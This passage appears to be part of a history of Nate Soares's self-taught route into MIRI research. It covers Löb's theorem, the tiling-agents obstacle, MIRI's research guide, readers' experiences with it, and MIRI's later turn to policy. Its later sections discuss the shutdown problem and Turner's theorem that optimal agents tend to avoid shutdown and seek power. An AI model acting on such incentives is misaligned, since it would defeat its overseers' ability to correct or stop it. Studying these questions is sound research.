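The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, and the incompleteness chapter of *Computability and Logic* shows how to build one. For any property that T can express, there is a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "G has this property". Here the property is "if this sentence is provable, then P", so T proves that G is equivalent to □G → P.

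Now suppose that T proves □P → P. The argument goes as follows:

1. T proves G → (□G → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By the first two conditions, T proves that if □G, then □(□G → P), and therefore that if □G and □□G, then □P.
3. By the third condition, □G already implies □□G. So T proves □G → □P.
4. By assumption, T proves □P → P. So T proves □G → P.
5. But that is equivalent to G, so T proves G.
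6. By the first condition, T proves □G. Together with step 4, this gives P.

In provability logic, □ is a symbol of the language, and one can study arguments like this without spelling out how to encode proofs as numbers.

### Why an agent cannot approve its successor

An agent tiles when it builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. The question, according to LessWrong's introduction to *tiling agents*, is how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep its goals.

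Suppose an agent A, like the one in MIRI's example, takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action will achieve its goal, and a proposed successor B follows the same rule. B will act later, with information that A doesn't have, so A can't check B's proofs in advance.

A can prove that B will take only actions that T proves will achieve the goal. To approve B, A must also prove that these actions really do achieve it. So for every action b that B might take, A needs to prove in T that "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal." This statement has the form □P → P, and by Löb's theorem, A can prove it only if A can already prove P. A can therefore give B general approval only if A can prove beforehand that every action open to B would work, in which case B has no need to look for proofs.

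The difficulty is that A can't approve even a copy of itself. A participant in MIRI's April 2013 workshop had briefly thought the problem was just that some safe successors have no safety proof, but later explained on LessWrong that this was not the issue. A cautious designer could do without those successors.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original system, and let each later system be the one before it plus the assumption that everything that earlier system proves is true. An agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, but the chain stops at T₀. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the Löbian obstacle as a sequence of agents with weaker and weaker theories.

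Halmos's infinite ordinals don't let the chain of successors continue forever. An agent at level ω could approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one, and if it chooses 1,000, the chain ends a thousand steps later. Any descending sequence of ordinals is finite because each non-empty set of ordinals has a smallest member.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found partial ways around this. According to Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), their paper constructs, in two ways, an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Weaver suggests letting the second agent only think, while the first keeps the power to act. The first agent then has to trust particular conclusions, which is easier than giving general permission. For an AI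 that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some of the code off limits.

### The December workshop

MIRI had been working on the problem all year. Its *2013 in Review* lists Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" approach among the three lines of work that progressed most at the April workshop. The sixth workshop ran from 14 to 20 December. One of its themes, as Fallenstein explains in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, was how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI invited Soares for the first two days, with the option of staying longer if things went well, which they did.

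Soares describes his contribution as helping Fallenstein discover "Fallenstein's Monster", a result about tiling agents. He wrote it up as one of the seven short reports that MIRI announced in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Fallenstein's "An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent" is another of the seven. Numbering theories with ordinals can't produce such a sequence. Weaver came on the first day and gave a tutorial on his paper.

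The last four of Soares's seven books were the ones relevant to this kind of work. *Computability and Logic* had taken him through Löb's theorem, and *The Logic of Provability* covered the same subject in more depth. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post announcing the tiling paper, Yudkowsky told readers that three of the paper's sections relied on ideas from model theory. Halmos had taught Soares the underlying set theory. But the workshop also gave him an experienced collaborator and a problem on which others had already made progress. His result is good evidence that he had learned enough to contribute, but much weaker evidence that he could have found such a problem alone. He said he was still far less productive than MIRI's other researchers.

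Yudkowsky conceded in the announcement that nobody could be certain the problem would carry over to realistic self-modifying systems, but he thought research had to start somewhere. Hibbard pointed out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. That was a fair objection, and the leading systems since then have not chosen their actions by proving theorems.

The mathematical work continued. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes a result by Fallenstein and Soares that certain proof-based agents can tile if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. Soares then extended the result to environments described by causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. Ten years later, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposed new logics to avoid the obstacle, because the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent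 can use them to reason about itself.

### Appointments and advice

In early January 2014, MIRI invited Soares to become a research associate. A commenter under *The mechanics of my recent productivity* explained that this meant an unpaid collaborator, and Soares kept his job at Google and continued donating. He credited the invitation only partly to his studying, since he had also "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people". His public reviews presumably helped with that, since Muehlhauser had been reading and answering them from the second one on.

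Soares became a full-time researcher on 1 April 2014. About a year after the original post, he reported that he had written twelve papers, nine of them as primary author, and compiled MIRI's technical agenda and its research guide. On 1 June 2015 he became MIRI's executive director.

At a reader's request, Soares had added reading advice to the post for people with a background like his. He recommended starting with *Naive Set Theory*, then reading *Computability and Logic* and the first two chapters of *Model Theory*, in that order. He had read the last two in the opposite order.

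## Who followed the route, and how it changed after 2014

In November 2014, during his first year on MIRI's staff, Soares replaced Helm's list, which he had learned from, with *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. The guide keeps a short set of basics, including set theory, logic and probability, then covers MIRI's open problems one at a time, with papers on each in roughly the order to read them. MIRI announced the replacement and promised to update the guide regularly.

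### The research guide

Helm's list ended at the textbooks, and Soares had needed advice from MIRI's circle to find out what came next, which the guide now explains. One research problem it describes is logical uncertainty. If someone drops a ball into a box with two exits, you might know exactly how the box's machinery works but not have had time to work out which exit the ball will take. Standard probability theory can't describe your uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Another is the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

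For tiling agents, Soares recommended first two chapters of *Model Theory*, then the paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, then one by Yudkowsky on the "procrastination paradox". In the paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point. Each day it proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the button alone, and nobody ever presses it. This agent trusts its own reasoning too much, whereas the Löbian obstacle comes from too little trust. A newcomer who read only the Yudkowsky and Herreshoff paper might spend months on a solution that fails because of the procrastination paradox.

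Soares dropped functional programming, algorithms, quantum computing, machine learning and the psychology books. He explained in the comments that Helm had listed subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while Soares wanted only what a reader needed to understand MIRI's current work. He soon changed his mind about *Model Theory* too. MIRI's copy of the guide later recommended an easier logic textbook by Herbert Enderton, and Soares told a reader that Enderton's book was enough by itself. Another reader was sorry to lose Helm's opening, where Helm had remarked that MIRI rarely met anyone who knew most of these fields. The reader wanted to show it to a friend who was afraid of not being clever enough.

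A commenter who was trying to write a general AI at home told Soares that MIRI's work was worthless to people like them, and that this ought to worry him. The commenter argued that every real AI program makes simplifications, and that a safety theorem is useless if these break its assumptions. They thought anyone working on the problem should at least read the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

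Soares answered with the example of Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described an algorithm that would play perfect chess on an impossibly fast computer. Shannon didn't need to know the programming tricks of the day, and it took about half a century to build a machine that beat the world champion. MIRI was likewise trying to work out what "friendly" meant before looking for a practical design. Another commenter pointed out that Shannon did know the rules of chess, and argued that if he had looked for a way to win any game, including football and tag, he would probably have found nothing useful. The commenter added that if practical AI research showed that MIRI had picked the wrong mathematical framework, people who ignored that research would keep using the wrong framework.

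Soares then said he was claiming only that MIRI's approach was promising and that one could understand it without knowing modern AI, and that three full-time researchers couldn't try everything. His reply was reasonable but didn't address the objection, which was about whether the approach would ever apply to real systems. He did add the AI textbook to the guide. Later versions also recommend a machine learning course, and a 2016 note directs readers to a second MIRI research agenda, on machine learning.

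### David and Halmos

In 2015 a LessWrong reader named David, inspired by Soares, set out to review every book in the guide, starting with *Naive Set Theory*. He had a thorough background in software but only about two months of university mathematics.

David spent at least as much time on other sources as on Halmos. He put the book down twice to finish others, first a popular account of Gödel's proof and then a survey of modern mathematics. He couldn't do the exercises because he had never learned how to write a proof, so he postponed them and ordered some books on the subject. He thought that *Naive Set Theory* was good, but not for beginners, and that MIRI should replace it in the guide. His experience suggests that practice with proofs matters more than college calculus, which Soares had guessed was enough preparation.

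Other readers had mixed results. One found the book very difficult after studying mostly continuous mathematics at university, but four months later was increasingly glad to have read it. Another worked through it but retained little, and did better with Enderton's longer book on set theory. The comments also led David to correct his review. He had taken Halmos's "one-to-one" to describe a function that pairs off two whole sets, when it only means that different elements map to different elements.

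### Alex Turner

Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, began with the same book in 2018. His series *Becoming Stronger*, which he posted as TurnTrout and subtitled "My journey through the MIRI research guide", has grown to fifteen book reviews. He finished Halmos in just over a week, alongside his courses. He stared at the proof of Zorn's lemma for three hours without success, then understood it on the bus home. He had no mathematics degree, so he tried to sketch each proof before reading it, to see whether his own version was rigorous enough. He still worried that he would get to a workshop and discover that his standards had been too low.

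Turner's best-known result from his doctorate concerns an old worry about AI, that an agent with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gain resources, because these help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into a theorem. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

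POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in s, and V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. E is the average over many possible reward functions. So power is roughly how well an agent could do from s, averaged over the goals it might have.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end with reward r, the agent collects r forever, so V* is r/(1 − γ), and the rest of the formula turns this back into r, which averages 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, it picks the one with the higher reward, and the average is 2/3.

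The theorem relies on symmetry. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and settle in one of two other states, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three final states, and only two put the highest reward on shutdown. In the other four, the agent does better by carrying on. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds whenever the options after one action include a copy of the options after another.

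The theorem is about optimal agents, and the paper leaves trained agents for later work. Turner came to think this was a serious weakness. In 2024 he wrote that the work had treated reward as the agent's goal, which isn't necessarily true of a trained system, and that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper.

Very little of this mathematics comes from the 2014 guide, in which Soares had said that Markov decision processes were useful to know about but not necessary for MIRI's work. As part of the same series, Turner read a textbook on reinforcement learning, the field that uses them most. He remembered real analysis best because he used it regularly in his research.

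In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* (2021), Turner says he had failed to retain about 95% of the content, despite working through dozens of exercises. He realized this partly when, in an interview in early 2020, he couldn't do a high-school calculus integral that he had revised the spring before. He had become better at reading and writing proofs, but he thought he hadn't improved much at this after the first few months.

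His main remedy was Anki, a flashcard program that repeats each card at increasing intervals. He also advised reading several books at once, choosing easier ones, and not finishing them. He had known the advice about easier books in 2018 but hadn't followed it, and he had also read Soares's posts on self-teaching. He thought following these few rules might have doubled what he got out of his studies. One reader rejected the flashcard advice, having tried flashcards several times without success, but endorsed the rest.

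A year later, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he was harder on himself. He had studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt he owed a debt until he knew as much as people like Yudkowsky. A list of prerequisites always gave him something to do next, so he could put off thinking about which problems mattered. He was still proud of having learned the mathematics, but he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking much earlier, because he couldn't imagine that work making the difference between success and failure. One commenter disagreed, having often used the paper to explain the problem to researchers at DeepMind.

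Turner did all of this while at a university, where he was already being paid to study computational chemistry. He found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, and he did an internship at Berkeley in 2018. For people without such support, a project called RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) turned the subjects behind MIRI's research into online lessons in 2018 and 2019.

### Whether MIRI would hire another Soares

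In 2019 a LessWrong user asked what would happen if Nate Soares had been born six years later and found the site that year with the same background. As far as the user could tell, MIRI had hired no new mathematicians since mid-2017. It no longer ran the kind of workshop where Soares had proved himself, and it now kept most of its results private by default, so an outsider would struggle even to learn what the open problems were. Its team might also have been large enough already.

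Some changes should have helped. MIRI had more money and had added a summer programme for mathematicians and workshops for computer scientists. More organisations were working on AI safety, so this younger Soares might have gone to OpenAI instead. Nobody from MIRI answered. One reader with a background close to Soares's had concluded that MIRI was full, "like one is full from a meal", and was going to take a mathematics degree.

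In March 2019, MIRI added a notice to the guide advising people with a software background to apply for engineering jobs, which required no familiarity with its research. MIRI now explains that its leaders became more worried in 2017 that advanced AI might arrive fairly soon, and started trying research that involved more engineering. Someone with Soares's background could well have got a job at MIRI as a programmer in 2019 without having read "Naïve Set Theory".

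The notice also includes advice from Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, for readers who still wanted to learn the mathematics. He had found the introductory course in every subfield helpful and the later ones much less so. He also recommended learning enough to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is an x for which f(x) = x, and the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem is closely related.

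By 2021 MIRI and its associates had several new lines of theory, and another reader asked whether the reading list still covered them. A MIRI researcher replied that the list had hardly changed since before he joined in 2015, and that he had read almost none of the books himself. He still thought it a fair place to start for someone who would want to understand minds from first principles even if MIRI switched to fighting global poverty. He advised anyone planning to spend two years on the books and then ask for a job to talk to someone at MIRI first. A second researcher listed the background for her own programme, mostly computational complexity, probability and the theory of machine learning.

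*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* (2022) compares this kind of work with machine learning safety research. Someone who fails at machine learning safety has still learned skills that industry pays for, and can earn a master's degree or a doctorate along the way. Someone who fails at agent foundations has spent perhaps three to twelve months' savings on knowledge that few employers want. They also have no journals to submit to, so they can't easily show a funder that their work is good.

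In a long reply to *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a commenter argued that the field was hard to enter because nobody yet knew the right concepts or skills, so nobody could teach them. MIRI had tried internships and workshops, the commenter said, but they had produced few new theorists. The commenter added that finding one's own way was a large part of the job, and that a smoother path might let in people who couldn't do it. The post's author answered that the obstacles also selected for people who had savings or happened to live near San Francisco. That seems right, since Soares had found his own way through the reading but also had a Google salary and a workshop to attend at the end.

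In June 2022 MIRI added another notice to the guide, explaining that it was hiring less and had stopped running its workshops for computer scientists. MIRI recommended starting with newer material, such as a post on how to get into independent research, and referred questions to someone at Redwood Research, a different organisation. The guide is still on MIRI's website with both notices at the top.

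### MIRI and Soares now

MIRI then gave up most of the research that the guide had prepared people for. Its leaders had become pessimistic in 2020 about solving the alignment problem in time, and after ChatGPT's success they turned to warning the public. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts policy and communications ahead of research. In June 2024 the agent foundations team left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, the researcher abramdemski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

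A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* was surprised that MIRI had just stopped supporting this research while calling for a global pause in AI development, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something like that research. The objection is good, but it assumes that the pause will happen, and MIRI had decided to put its effort into bringing one about. One employee, giving a personal view in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and thought its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agents.

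MIRI now holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. In 2025 its technical governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. By autumn 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos, including one on what Chinese officials had said about cooperating on AI, and running a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch.

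Soares is MIRI's president. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. In a podcast interview, he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50% (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). When he defended the research guide in 2014, he estimated that human-level AI was about fifty years away on average, with a range from five to 150. Working out the foundations first made much more sense on that timeline.

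People who want to enter AI safety can now apply to training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with an experienced researcher. In 2022 one of its organisers hoped it would also train theorists like MIRI's. Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is one of its mentors. Most of the past projects highlighted on his MATS page are experiments on trained systems, such as changing a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity.
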